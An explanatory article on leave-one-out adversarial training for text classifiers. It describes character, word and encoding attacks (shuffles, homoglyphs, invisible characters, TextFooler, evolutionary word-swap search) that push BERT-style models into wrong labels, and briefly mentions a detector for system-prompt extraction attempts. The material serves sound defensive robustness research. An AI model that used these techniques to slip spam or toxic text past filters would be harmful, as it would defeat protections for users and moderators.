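# Leave-one-out adversarial training against unseen text attacks

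## Text attacks, adversarial training and the unknown attack

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as spam or legitimate, or toxic or harmless. A spammer has a reason to change a message's wording or spelling so that the filter picks the wrong label but the recipient still understands the message. An attack is a procedure that alters a text so that a model makes a mistake while a human still reads the same meaning. The unaltered text is called the clean text. One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled attacked text to the examples from which the model learns.

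Developers rarely know which attack their model will face. Leave-one-out adversarial training simulates this situation by training a model on all but one of a set of attacks, then testing it on the one left out. Eger and Benz (2020) applied the method to a catalogue of ten attacks in *From Hero to Zéroe*, and their experiment is the main source of evidence about it.

### Why a model fails where a reader does not

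*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for attacking text models, gives an example using a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier labelled the line "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the line negative with 100% confidence. The table shows this swap beside three cruder alterations of the same line.

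| Alteration | Text |
|---|---|
| None (clean text) | Perfect performance by the actor |
| Typo | Perfwct perfornance by the actor |
| Vowels removed | Prfct prfrmnc by the ctr |
| Lookalike characters | Pęrfėct pėrförmāncę by the āctör |
| Synonym | Spotless performance by the actor |

Only the synonym example comes with a recorded model error. The other three illustrate the kinds of rules that Eger and Benz catalogued. Most readers will understand all four examples. Eger and Benz chose their attacks with that in mind, because people recognise a letter by its general shape and those who text are familiar with missing vowels.

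Readers may read straight over such typos. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) showed ten people 100 sentences for three seconds each and asked them to spot typos. Each sentence had one typo, placed in the word that mattered most to BERT's decision, and the participants noticed something in about 16 sentences on average. The test was small, and it measured noticing rather than understanding.

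Much of the model's trouble with the misspelled versions starts with the tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens (units from a fixed vocabulary) before the model processes it. The model then looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each token. A common word usually has its own token. BERT's tokeniser splits any other word into subwords by taking the longest opening stretch that its vocabulary contains, then repeating this on the remainder.

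Splitting words into subword tokens works well for "communicates". Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show that it becomes "communicate" plus "s", and the two embeddings together come close to the meaning of the whole word. Splitting works badly for misspellings such as "natuee" (for "nature"), which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather"), which becomes "rat" and "hee". The model can't use what it has learned about the token "nature", because that token is no longer in the input.

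Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much text corruption disturbs the token sequence across five families of tokenisers. At the same rate of corruption, random character changes disturbed it four to ten times as much as dropping whole words did. Part of the difference arises because a word contains several characters, any of which can change. If one character in ten changes, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of being hit, whereas dropping one word in ten hits 10% of words. The gap per edit is smaller, with one character substitution altering about 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one deleted word 1.0 to 1.7.

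Their comparison of models is better evidence for the mechanism. They gave four models the same further training. Three of the models split text into subwords, while the fourth reads single characters and so has no words to break up. With a tenth of the characters corrupted, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean performance and the subword models kept between 49% and 55%. All four handled dropped words about equally well. The type of vocabulary also seems to matter. *TokSuite* (2025) found that single-character errors tended to harm tokenisers that keep whole words together more than those that already use small pieces.

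Tokenisation only partly explains why these attacks work. Tao and colleagues also found that a word edit shifted the model's representation of a sentence about three times as far as a character edit that disturbed the token sequence equally. And broken tokens can't explain "spotless", which is a correctly spelled English word. In that case, the classifier presumably never learned from its training reviews that two words with the same meaning must lead to the same label.

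BERT is also an old model, so the 2020 results should not be assumed to hold for the newest large models. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 came close to human resilience to misspellings. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters lost only about 3% on two Chinese-language tasks when its text was split into tokens in an unusual way. The characters were intact in that test, so it isolates the effect of segmentation. The 2020 results remain relevant to classification, where people still use smaller models like BERT. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, built their benchmark of defences on BERT and its relatives because the small generative models they tried, such as Llama3-8B, were less accurate on clean text.

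### Random attacks and search-based attacks

An attacker can alter text with or without using information from the model, and the two cases differ enough that a defence that works against one may not work against the other.

A random attack alters text by a fixed random rule and needs no access to the classifier. Eger and Benz's version goes through the words of a text in random order, alters each with a set probability, and stops once a chosen share of the words has changed. They argue that an attack without access to the classifier is the realistic case on social media, since an ordinary user has neither the training data nor unrestricted access to the model's predictions.

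A search-based attack repeatedly queries the model and keeps the alterations that do the most damage. Morris and colleagues divide such attacks into four parts: a goal that defines success, such as a changed label; a transformation that proposes alterations; constraints that reject those too far from the original; and a search method that queries the model to choose among the rest. The search has to be selective because the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Yoo and Qi (2021) note in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, which is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ for twenty words with ten substitutes each.

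*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a search that works like breeding. It starts with 60 copies of a text, each with up to five words replaced, and uses the target model to score them. Copies that bring the model closer to an error are more likely to become parents. The search mixes the parents' replacements, adds new ones and repeats until the label flips or about twenty rounds have passed. In the best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for an older search-based attack.

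There is reason to discount that figure somewhat, and it applies to many search-based attacks.

 

Singh and colleagues placed no constraint on semantic similarity in their search, and their attack changed almost twice as many words as its rivals. Their own example turns "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty", which keeps the sentiment but changes the fruit. Some of the errors may therefore come from texts that a strict definition of an attack would exclude.

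Even so, consulting the model clearly helps an attacker. Sun and colleagues put a single typo into each sentence of a film-review test on which BERT scored 92.9%. Accuracy fell to 86.1% when the typo was in a randomly chosen word, and to 69.0% when it was in the word that was most informative according to BERT's gradients. An attacker could also plausibly get the access that a search needs. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested commercial spam-detection services, two of which return a coarse numerical spam score to anyone who submits a text.

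### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its errors on clean text as small as possible. Adversarial training adds the errors on attacked text to the sum. Yoo and Qi write the objective in this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \lambda\, L\big(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $D$ is the training data, which pairs each text $x$ with its correct label $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. The loss $L$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. $A$ is the attack, so $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered version of $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much attacked text counts relative to clean text. (Yoo and Qi call it $\alpha$ and set it to 1; Eger and Benz use $\alpha$ for an attack.) With $\lambda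 = 0$, the formula gives ordinary training.

Both terms use the same label $y$, so the method assumes that the attack preserves the text's meaning. An attack that changes the meaning adds wrongly labeled texts to the training data. A search-based attack $A$ depends on the model's current parameters $\theta$, so its most damaging alterations change during training. A random attack ignores $\theta$, so developers can generate all its altered texts once, before training starts.

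A stricter form of adversarial training uses the worst alteration of each text, the one with the highest loss. Wang and Lin explain that finding this alteration takes a lot of computation because text changes by whole characters and words rather than by small numerical steps. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the simplest and most common approach is to attack a normally trained model and add the resulting texts to the training set.

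Training a model on attacked text does not guarantee that it will withstand the attack. Kumar and colleagues added random typos to their whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so BERT learned from text with the same share of typos as the test set. With 10% of characters mistyped, it still scored only 0.62 on film reviews, compared with 0.93 without typos.

### The attack that the defender does not know

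Matched training means training on the same attack that the test uses. Eger and Benz call its results an "unrealistic upper bound", since the defender would have to know the attack in advance. Under the formula, a broader mix could still do better on some attack, so the bound is a practical expectation rather than a theorem, though it is a sensible basis for comparison.

Yoo and Qi observed in 2021 that most studies used adversarial training only to show better resistance to the attack in the training data, which they found "hardly surprising". Five years later, Salman and colleagues made much the same complaint about research on spam filters, noting that studies that do try other attacks usually add one or two of the same category.

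Mismatched training, on one attack with a test on a different one, removes the foreknowledge. It also wastes information, because a real defender knows of many attacks and has no reason to train on just one. Leave-one-out training uses everything the defender could plausibly have. The name recalls leave-one-out cross-validation in statistics, where an analyst fits a model to all data points but one and then predicts the missing point. Here the missing item is a whole attack. If the attack pool, the full set of attacks, contains $A_1$ to $A_K$ and $A_h$ is the held-out attack, the second term of the objective becomes an average over the others:

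$$\frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq h} L\big(\theta, A_k(x), y\big)$$

The researcher then tests the model on text altered by $A_h$ and repeats the process, holding out each attack in turn. Eger and Benz describe their mix as equal parts from each remaining attack, but give no formula.

They consider this the most plausible setting for a defence against an unknown new attack. The attack is unknown only in the sense that the model has never trained on it. The defender knows other attacks and can generate text with them, and the task, labels and language are the same in training and test. A leave-one-out result is therefore evidence about a new way of altering familiar kinds of text, but not direct evidence about a new topic, language or type of abuse. The researchers also know the held-out attack, since they put it in the pool themselves, possibly alongside a very similar one. Wang and Lin go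 further in response to the defender's ignorance of the attack, and prefer defences that don't rely on knowing how an attacker generates substitutes.

### The three tasks and their measures

Eger and Benz experimented with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more data, on three tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the model assigns each word one of 17 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. In natural language inference, it classifies whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In toxic comment classification, it gives each online comment any labels that apply, such as "threat", "insult" and "identity hate".

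The measure for the first two tasks is accuracy, the share of labels the model gets right. For toxic comments it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the model scores a random comment with a given label higher than a random one without it.

Guessing scores about 16% accuracy in tagging, about 33% accuracy in inference and 50% AUROC in toxicity classification. On clean text, RoBERTa scored about 97%, 90% and 93% respectively. An attack can therefore lower the tagging score by about 81 points before the model does no better than guessing, but the toxicity score by only about 43. A ten-point gain is a much larger share of the possible damage in toxicity classification than in tagging.

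## Choosing the attacks and deciding which ones count as different

The difficulty of a leave-one-out test depends on the attack pool. If the pool contains an attack similar to the held-out one, the model trains on examples much like the test examples, and a good score is weak evidence that it can resist attacks unlike those it trained on.

### The ten attacks in Zéroe

Eger and Benz wanted their benchmark, Zéroe, to cover as many readable character-level attacks as possible, and left out synonym swaps and rewritten sentences. The last column of the table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on natural language inference at the low and high perturbation levels, without adversarial training. For comparison, its accuracy on clean text is about 90%, and guessing would give 33%.

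| Attack | Operation | Words it can alter | Example | Accuracy at p = 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | Three letters or more | attacks → aacttks | 68% / 52% |
| Full shuffle | Shuffles all letters | Two letters or more | attacks → tstkaac | 70% / 38% |
| Intruders | Inserts one symbol, or a space, between letters | Three letters or more | harmless → h}ar}m}less | 76% / 35% |
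| Vowel removal | Deletes a, e, i, o and u | Four letters or more, unless all are vowels | attacks → ttcks | 72% / 41% |
| Truncation | Deletes the last letter | Three letters or more | attacks → attack | 80% / 72% |
| Segmentation | Joins neighbouring words | No stated limit | attacks are → attacksare | 86% / 69% |
| Keyboard typos | Replaces letters with neighbours on the keyboard | No stated limit | attacks → attaxks | 77% / 44% |
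| Natural typos | Substitutes a misspelling from Wikipedia's edit history | Words with a recorded misspelling | attacks → attacs | 78% / 56% |
| Phonetic | Respells the word to sound the same | No stated limit | attacks → attaks | 87% / 83% |
| Visual | Replaces letters with similar-looking characters | No stated limit | are → āre | 53% / 34% |

Most of these operations need only a simple rule, but the phonetic and visual attacks rely on trained models. For the phonetic attack, one model turns a word's spelling into its pronunciation and another turns the pronunciation back into a spelling. The attack keeps the result only if it sounds close enough to the original. For the visual attack, Eger and Benz trained a network on small images of about 65,000 characters to give similarly shaped characters similar lists of numbers. Each letter's possible replacements are the 20 characters whose lists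 are closest to its own.

Anyone who rebuilds the catalogue should check the code as well as the description. The three-letter minimum for inner shuffle has no effect, because a three-letter word has only one inner letter. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), the source of the keyboard and natural typos, sets the minimum at four. Eger and Benz's own example of vowel removal turns "are" into "r", although their rule exempts words of three letters or fewer. The number of attacks also varies, from nine in their abstract to ten in their catalogue. The tagging experiment omits segmentation because two joined words have no single correct grammatical category.

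### Why equal p does not mean equal strength

Because p is both the chance of altering each word and the cap on the share of words altered, the average share is slightly below p. In a ten-word sentence at p = 0.5, the procedure alters about 4.4 words on average.

Some attacks also have a character-level probability, φ, which Eger and Benz set equal to p. In the visual attack, φ is the chance of replacing each letter of a selected word. For intruders, it is the chance of inserting a symbol into each gap between letters. The two probabilities multiply, so the visual attack alters about p² of all letters, while truncation always takes one letter from a selected word. Ignoring the cap, a text of 100 five-letter words would undergo these changes on average:

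| Attack | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation: letters deleted | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Visual: letters replaced | 20 | 125 | 320 |
| Intruders: symbols inserted | 16 | 100 | 256 |

Moving from the low to the high level makes truncation four times as heavy and the other two attacks sixteen times as heavy.

Attacks that change the same number of letters can also differ in strength. At p = 0.2 in this example, the visual attack and truncation change the same number of letters, but the visual attack changes fewer words because it leaves about a third of the five-letter words it selects unchanged. Yet in Eger and Benz's test, the visual attack lowered inference accuracy to 53%, compared with 80% for truncation. They attribute this partly to characters missing from RoBERTa's vocabulary, which can produce so many tokens that the model cuts off the end of the text.

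Other attacks are weaker than their p suggests. The phonetic attack often returned the original spelling or discarded its result, so it changed few words. Segmentation joins the first pair of words with probability φ, the next with φ² and so on, to avoid very long words. If this rule is read literally, the average number of joins per text is at most φ/(1 − φ), regardless of the text's length, which is 0.25 at the low level and 4 at the high level. The decay may restart after each gap, which would allow more joins. The natural typo attack can only change words on its list of misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk's lists covered only 37% to 51% of the words in their French, German and Czech texts, and an English list with similar coverage could not reach p = 0.8.

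A tester who wants attacks of comparable strength could match them on edit distance (the number of single-character changes) instead of p. Eger and Benz found that damage rose roughly linearly with edit distance. The match would still be imperfect, as the comparison of visual and truncation attacks shows.

### Attacks that should stay out of the pool

Full shuffle is a doubtful choice for the catalogue. Eger and Benz included it for completeness and did not expect people to read it well. If people can't recover the meaning of the shuffled text, a model's failure on it isn't evidence of a gap between the model and human readers.

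Word swaps raise a more serious version of this problem, because a reader may understand the altered text but give it a different label. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million altered texts that fooled a classifier, produced by twelve named attacks. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". People rated 5,581 of the altered texts, and the original label still held for about 81% of those from abuse detection but only about 51% of those from sentiment analysis. The collection probably over-represents changed meanings because it contains only successful attacks, but the sentiment figure is low enough that a tester should check a sample from each word-level attack before including that attack.

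The attack also has to reach the model intact. Salman and colleagues sent altered text messages between real phones, ten for each combination of attack, network service and receiving device. Invisible characters and homoglyphs (characters from another script that look the same as ordinary letters) survived. Control characters that reverse the direction of the text did not, so the researchers excluded that attack from their realistic setting. They also did not let their visible attacks alter links and phone numbers, which a spammer presumably needs to keep working.

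### Attacks that overlap

Natural typos include phonetic errors, missing letters, wrong word forms, key swaps and combinations of these. If a tester holds out keyboard typos and trains on everything else, the natural typos in the training mix will still include some keyboard typos. Holding out the phonetic attack causes the same problem. In Eger and Benz's sample sentence, the natural version of "attacks" is "attacs" and the phonetic version is "attaks", each with one letter missing. The natural version of "are" is "rae", which full shuffle would produce one time in six.

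The overlap is partial. Belinkov and Bisk took their Czech misspellings from essays by non-native speakers, who made errors no keyboard rule would generate, such as confusing similar consonants and choosing wrong word endings.

Related attacks can still make a sensible test if the tester states what the test measures. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation (2019)* describes a translation model trained on four artificial edits: substituting, swapping, deleting and inserting letters. Each edit had a 10% chance of affecting a given token, and the researchers reserved natural errors for the test. They argued that natural errors are hard to collect in quantity, so a developer would often have to train without them. The split reproduces that situation well. But many human typos are single swaps or deletions, so the test measures whether artificial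 errors prepare a model for real ones, not how the model handles an unfamiliar operation.

The two shuffles overlap differently. Every output of inner shuffle is also a possible output of full shuffle, but usually an uncommon one. For a word of $n$ different letters, full shuffle leaves the first and last letters in place with probability $1/(n(n-1))$, which is one in 12 for a four-letter word and one in 56 for an eight-letter word. Holding out inner shuffle therefore leaves few exact copies of its outputs in the training mix. The mix still contains a lot of text whose words have the right letters in the wrong order, and learning to handle that may be more useful to the model than seeing exact copies. In Eger and Benz's measurements of transfer, the two shuffles form a group of their own.

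### Search-based attacks with shared parts

The names of search-based attacks usually reveal little about how much the attacks have in common. Morris and colleagues introduced a four-part description (goal, transformation, constraints and search method) that makes the overlap visible. The six attacks below can share the goal of causing any wrong label, and they search in much the same way, by ranking words by their influence on the model's prediction and altering the most influential ones first. They differ mainly in their transformations and constraints.

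| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swaps a word for a neighbour in a synonym-adjusted embedding | Similar word embedding, same grammatical category, similar sentence meaning |
| A2T | Swaps a word for a neighbour in a synonym-adjusted embedding | Same grammatical category, similar sentence meaning |
| BAE | Swaps a word for one that BERT predicts from context | Same grammatical category, similar sentence meaning |
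| PWWS | Swaps a word for a synonym from the WordNet dictionary | No check on grammar or sentence meaning |
| DeepWordBug | Inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters | At most 30 character edits |
| TextBugger | Edits characters, or swaps in a lookalike character or neighbouring word | Similar sentence meaning |

Yoo and Qi designed A2T as a faster attack for training. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence changes. A2T instead estimates every word's influence from the gradients of a single pass through the model, and it compares sentence meanings with a smaller network. In a timing comparison, A2T took about 6,000 seconds and TextFooler took 17,300. Both attacks draw replacement words from the same kind of source, so a model trained on A2T has already seen many of the swaps TextFooler would try. PWWS is a better test of that model because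 it takes its synonyms from a dictionary. BAE differs even more because it proposes words that fit the context but may not be synonyms.

Six of the sixteen attacks in the library that Morris and colleagues built also choose replacement words from a synonym-adjusted embedding, so a tester could hold out one of them and still train on five others that use the same kind of source.

Short descriptions of attacks can also hide overlap. Morris and colleagues' summary table lists only character edits for TextBugger, but the settings the library runs also include lookalike characters and word swaps. TextBugger looks like DeepWordBug with a different constraint in the table, but the word swaps also relate it to TextFooler.

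Sometimes it's impossible to tell from the output alone which attack produced it. Asthana and colleagues show DeepWordBug turning "amateurish" into "aateurish", but an attack by Pruthi and colleagues can also delete letters and could have produced the same misspelling. The collection also counts TextBugger twice, once from each of two software toolkits. The two versions succeeded at different rates (57% and 79% on one set of film reviews), but training on one and testing on the other would hardly be a test against an unknown attack.

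Asthana and colleagues also trained a program to recognise attacks. It distinguished attacked from clean text 91.7% of the time but named the right attack only 66.7% of the time. Naming the attack is harder partly because there are more possible answers. Still, a tester could treat attacks that such a program confuses with each other as near-duplicates when dividing the pool.

### Holding out an attack, a family or a level

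A tester can hold out a single attack, a family of attacks that work similarly, or every attack at one level. Character-level attacks edit letters, and word-level attacks replace words. Sentence-level attacks rewrite whole sentences, for example by translating a text into another language and back, as *destroR* (2025) does with Bangla text. Encoding-level attacks change the character codes but leave the text looking the same.

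Holding out one attack supports a claim about a new attack when the defender may already know similar ones. That claim is useful because new public tools will often recombine old parts, and Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use whatever public tool is most convenient. Holding out a family supports a claim about an unfamiliar operation, and holding out a level supports a claim about a different kind of alteration. Eger and Benz held out one attack at a time from a pool of almost entirely character-level attacks, so their experiment directly supports only the first claim.

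Calling groups of attacks "families" doesn't guarantee that they use different operations. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a "leave-one-attack-family-out" test of a detector for messages that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each of the four families is a single named attack method. The detector caught 99.98% of held-out attacks on average, which is a strong result for new methods. Whether it also applies to new operations depends on how much the four methods have in common.

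Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, took more care over the split. They attacked a model that chooses among named options, and sorted their alterations into four families that a defence could use and nine that it could not. They also froze the code of one defence, a program that cleans the text, before producing any held-out results. But one held-out family reworded the instructions in a training family ("answer neutral", for instance), and training on one kind of inserted sentence also protected against related kinds. Their character attacks overlapped in a similar way, with Cyrillic lookalikes available to the defence and Greek ones held out. Khan and P acknowledge that they knew about all the families when they designed the defence, and that each family's score applies to their few handwritten examples rather than to the whole family.

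Grouping attacks into families by how well training transfers between them is also risky, because poor transfer between families would then be partly a result of the grouping. Sorting attacks by operation before training any model avoids this.

### One pool, split three ways

Suppose a tester assembles the following ten attacks.

| Attack | Family | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Reordering letters | Character |
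| Full shuffle | Reordering letters | Character |
| Keyboard typos | Replacing characters | Character |
| Visible lookalikes ("0" for "o") | Replacing characters | Character |
| Homoglyphs (Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a") | Replacing characters | Encoding |
| Invisible characters | Inserting characters | Encoding |
| TextFooler | Replacing words | Word |
| PWWS | Replacing words | Word |
| Paraphrase | Rewriting sentences | Sentence |
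| Back-translation | Rewriting sentences | Sentence |

The tester wants to know how a model would perform against inner shuffle. All three versions use the same attacked test texts and differ only in the training mix.

| Held out | Attacks left for training | What a good score would support |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle alone | Nine, including full shuffle | The model resists a new way of shuffling letters |
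| The reordering family | Eight, including keyboard typos | The model resists shuffling after learning from other kinds of edit |
| The character level | Six, none of them visible edits to letters | The model resists shuffling without training on visible letter edits |

Holding out more attacks at once also makes the training mix less varied, so a lower score could come from the lost variety instead of the absence of closely related attacks. To separate the two, the tester could hold out inner shuffle with one unrelated attack, such as PWWS, and compare the result with the family split, which also leaves eight attacks in the mix. Wider splits also give fewer results to average, since this pool allows ten tests by attack, five by family and four by level.

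For homoglyphs, holding out the family is stricter than holding out the level. The family hold-out also removes keyboard typos and visible lookalikes, which leaves seven attacks for training. Holding out the encoding level removes only homoglyphs and invisible characters, so the model still trains on visible lookalikes. Researchers also disagree about which attacks belong to which level. Salman and colleagues separate homoglyphs from visible lookalikes because readers can't see a homoglyph swap, while *Modeling the Attack* (2025) puts homoglyphs and invisible characters at the character level with ordinary typos. Under that scheme, holding out the character level would remove six of the ten attacks and leave only the word and sentence attacks for training. A tester who reports a score on "an unseen level" therefore needs to list the attacks that stayed in training.

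## Building the training mix and running the training

A leave-one-out result is only valid for a model that has never trained on the held-out attack, so the tester has to train a separate model for each attack in the pool. The steps are:

1. Fix the attack pool and the perturbation levels, and split the clean texts into training, validation and test sets.
2. Choose one attack to hold out.
3. Alter the training texts with the other attacks, giving each attack and each level an equal share. Keep some texts clean if the design calls for it.
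4. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on this mix.
5. Test the model on clean text and on text altered by the held-out attack at every level.
6. Return the attack to the pool, hold out the next one and repeat from step 3.

The pseudocode below follows the same procedure, with c as the share of training texts that stay clean.

```
for each attack h in the pool:
    known = all attacks in the pool except h
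    mix = []
    for each training text x with label y:
        with probability c:
            add (x, y) to mix
        otherwise:
            a = one attack drawn at random from known
            p = one level drawn at random from {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}
            add (a(x, p), y) to mix
    model = train(fresh copy of the pretrained model, mix)
    score[h, clean] = test(model, clean test texts)
    for each level p in {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}:
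        score[h, p] = test(model, test texts altered by h at level p)
```

Leave-one-out training on a pool of n attacks requires n models, one for each held-out attack. Eger and Benz report results for 29 such models, nine for tagging and ten each for inference and toxicity. A comparison with matched training requires another n models, and the undefended model brings the total to 2n + 1, or 21 for a pool of ten. Yoo and Qi trained each of their models three times from different random seeds. Doing the same here would raise the total from 21 to 63.

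The validation set, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, must not contain the held-out attack. If a tester stops training when the score on that attack peaks, the result relies on information that a defender would not have about an unknown attack. In its test of prompt-leakage detectors, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* keeps each held-out family out of both training and validation, and splits the other families 80/20 between the two.

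### How much text each attack gets

Eger and Benz divide their mix equally among levels as well as attacks. Their paper doesn't give the total size of the mix or the share of clean text in it, and it refers readers to the public code for the models' settings. The table shows what each attack would get if the mix were the same size as the original training set and contained no clean text.

| Task | Training texts | Attacks left in the mix | Texts per attack and level | Texts per level in matched training |
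|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 13,000 | 8 | about 540 | about 4,300 |
| Inference | 550,000 | 9 | about 20,400 | about 183,000 |
| Toxicity | 560,000 | 9 | about 20,700 | about 187,000 |

The alternative is to give each attack as much text as it gets in matched training. For tagging, the mix would then contain 8 × 13,000 = 104,000 sentences.

The choice of total affects how to interpret a comparison with matched training. With a fixed total, the leave-one-out model in tagging trains on each attack only an eighth as much as the matched model does. A low score might then mean that 540 sentences were too few to learn from, even if training on those attacks could help. With the larger total, the leave-one-out model trains on eight times as many altered sentences as the matched model, so some of its gain could come from the extra training. A tester with enough computing time could run both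 versions. If the scores barely differ, the size of the mix doesn't explain the result.

Eger and Benz's wording suggests that they trained on attacked text only. Their leave-one-out taggers scored between 95.3% and 95.7% on clean sentences, only one or two points below the undefended model. These scores don't show whether the mix included clean sentences, because attacked text alone could plausibly produce them. The three levels average 0.5, so at least half of the words in such a mix would be unaltered.

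### A multi-attack algorithm for search-based attacks

The pseudocode above suits random attacks. A search-based attack needs a model to search against before there is anything to put in the mix. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, give a procedure for this case, which they call Algorithm 2:

1. Train the model on the clean dataset D for a set number of epochs (full passes through the data).
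2. Make a copy of D, called D′.
3. For each attack in the training set, go through the texts in D and alter them to fool the model from step 1. Stop when the number of altered texts reaches a fraction γ of D, or when the texts run out. Add the altered texts to D′ with their original labels.
4. Shuffle D′ and continue training the model on it for a set number of epochs.

Algorithm 2 takes the number of attacks to exclude as an input, and leave-one-out training sets that number to one. Bespalov and colleagues describe doing this with five attacks they adapted from general-purpose ones, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug. In their main experiment, they trained on all five and tested with a sixth attack of their own, ToxicTrap.

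γ applies to each attack separately, so with K attacks in training, D′ contains (1 + Kγ) times as many texts as D, and the clean share is 1/(1 + Kγ). With five attacks, half of the mix is clean at γ = 0.2 and a sixth at γ = 1. If every text counts equally in training, Kγ acts as λ, the weight on attacked text in the training objective. Bespalov and colleagues give no value for γ, so the proportions of their mix are unknown.

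As written, the algorithm starts each attack from the first text in D, so with a small γ all the attacks alter the same texts and the rest of the dataset appears only in clean form. Shuffling the data before attacking it, as Yoo and Qi do, fixes this.

Adversarial training can also change the balance of labels in the training mix. Bespalov and colleagues attacked only toxic texts, since their attacker wants toxic comments to pass as harmless, so every added example was toxic. Their offensive-tweet classifier's recall on clean text (the share of each class it correctly identifies, averaged over classes) fell from 71% to 64% after training on five attacks. They attribute the loss to the larger number of attacked examples. AUROC barely changed, from 0.935 to 0.932, which would fit a model that still ranks tweets well but now predicts some labels too often. Adding clean harmless tweets to restore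 the original balance would be an easy way to check this.

### Generating examples once or repeatedly

Algorithm 2 generates all its attacked texts once, against the cleanly trained model, so many of them may be out of date after one more epoch. Yoo and Qi instead generate new examples before every epoch. They train for one clean epoch and then three adversarial ones.

Regenerating even more often, before each small batch of training texts, is common in work on images but impractical here. Many text attacks run other neural networks to check that an alteration preserves the meaning, and Yoo and Qi note that one popular sentence encoder takes up to 9 GB of memory on a GPU that must also hold the model being trained. To save time, they also limit their attack to 200 queries per text during training, compared with 2,000 in the test, so the model faces a more thorough search in the test.

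Regenerating takes especially many queries in a leave-one-out test. Suppose a tester has ten attacks, 20,000 training texts and γ = 0.2, so each attack alters 4,000 texts, and each altered text takes 50 queries. (ToxicTrap needed about 48 against the undefended tweet classifier.) Generating once takes 10 × 4,000 × 50 = 2 million queries. All ten models can share these attacked texts because the clean phase is the same whichever attack the tester leaves out.

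If the examples are regenerated before each of three epochs, the models can share them only in the first. After that the models differ, so each one needs new examples from its own nine attacks. The second and third epochs take 2 × 10 × 9 × 4,000 × 50 = 36 million queries, which brings the total to 38 million, 19 times as many as generating the examples once.

The real ratio is probably higher, because models become harder to attack as they train. Against the tweet classifier trained on five attacks, ToxicTrap needed 78 queries per text instead of 48. On a larger dataset of Wikipedia comments, training on a single attack lengthened the attack run from 939 to 3,546 seconds.

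It is unclear whether regeneration is worth the extra queries, because neither Yoo and Qi nor Bespalov and colleagues trained the same model with and without it. There is better evidence for other ways to reduce queries. Yoo and Qi found that attacking a larger fraction γ of the film reviews in their training set did not reliably make the model more robust, so γ can be small. The search method also affects the number of queries. On the Wikipedia comments, a greedy search that alters the most influential words first succeeded 99.3% of the time with 48 queries per text. A beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions at once, succeeded 99.7% of the time but needed 659.

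Most random attacks take little computation, so a program can shuffle or delete letters as it loads each sentence. Altering the text differently in every epoch keeps the model from memorising particular misspellings.

The same randomly altered texts can be used to test every model, but a search-based attack has to run a new search for each model. *SHIELD* (2020) tests a defence on 14 attacks, three datasets and four model architectures, which required 168 separate sets of attacked texts. A leave-one-out version would need no more sets, since each model is tested only on its own held-out attack, but it would need 168 trained models instead of the 12 that *SHIELD* needed.

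### Choosing the proportions

A larger share of clean text helps a classifier on ordinary text, which is most of what many classifiers receive, but leaves less training on attacked text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which studies short phrases that fool a classifier when added to almost any text, compares three training sets: the original film reviews plus 60% of the attacked samples, the original reviews plus all of the attacked samples, and the attacked samples alone. A leave-one-out tester could make the same comparison, as long as they choose the mix by its results on clean text and the known attacks, not on the held-out attack.

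Giving each attack an equal share of the training mix is the natural default when the defender has no idea which attack will come. This weighting isn't neutral, because it depends on how finely the tester has divided the pool. If the pool has two shuffling attacks, shuffling gets twice the weight of an operation that appears only once. Equal shares per family would correct this. Equal shares of text also don't mean equal amounts of alteration, since the phonetic attack contributes a lot of nearly clean text.

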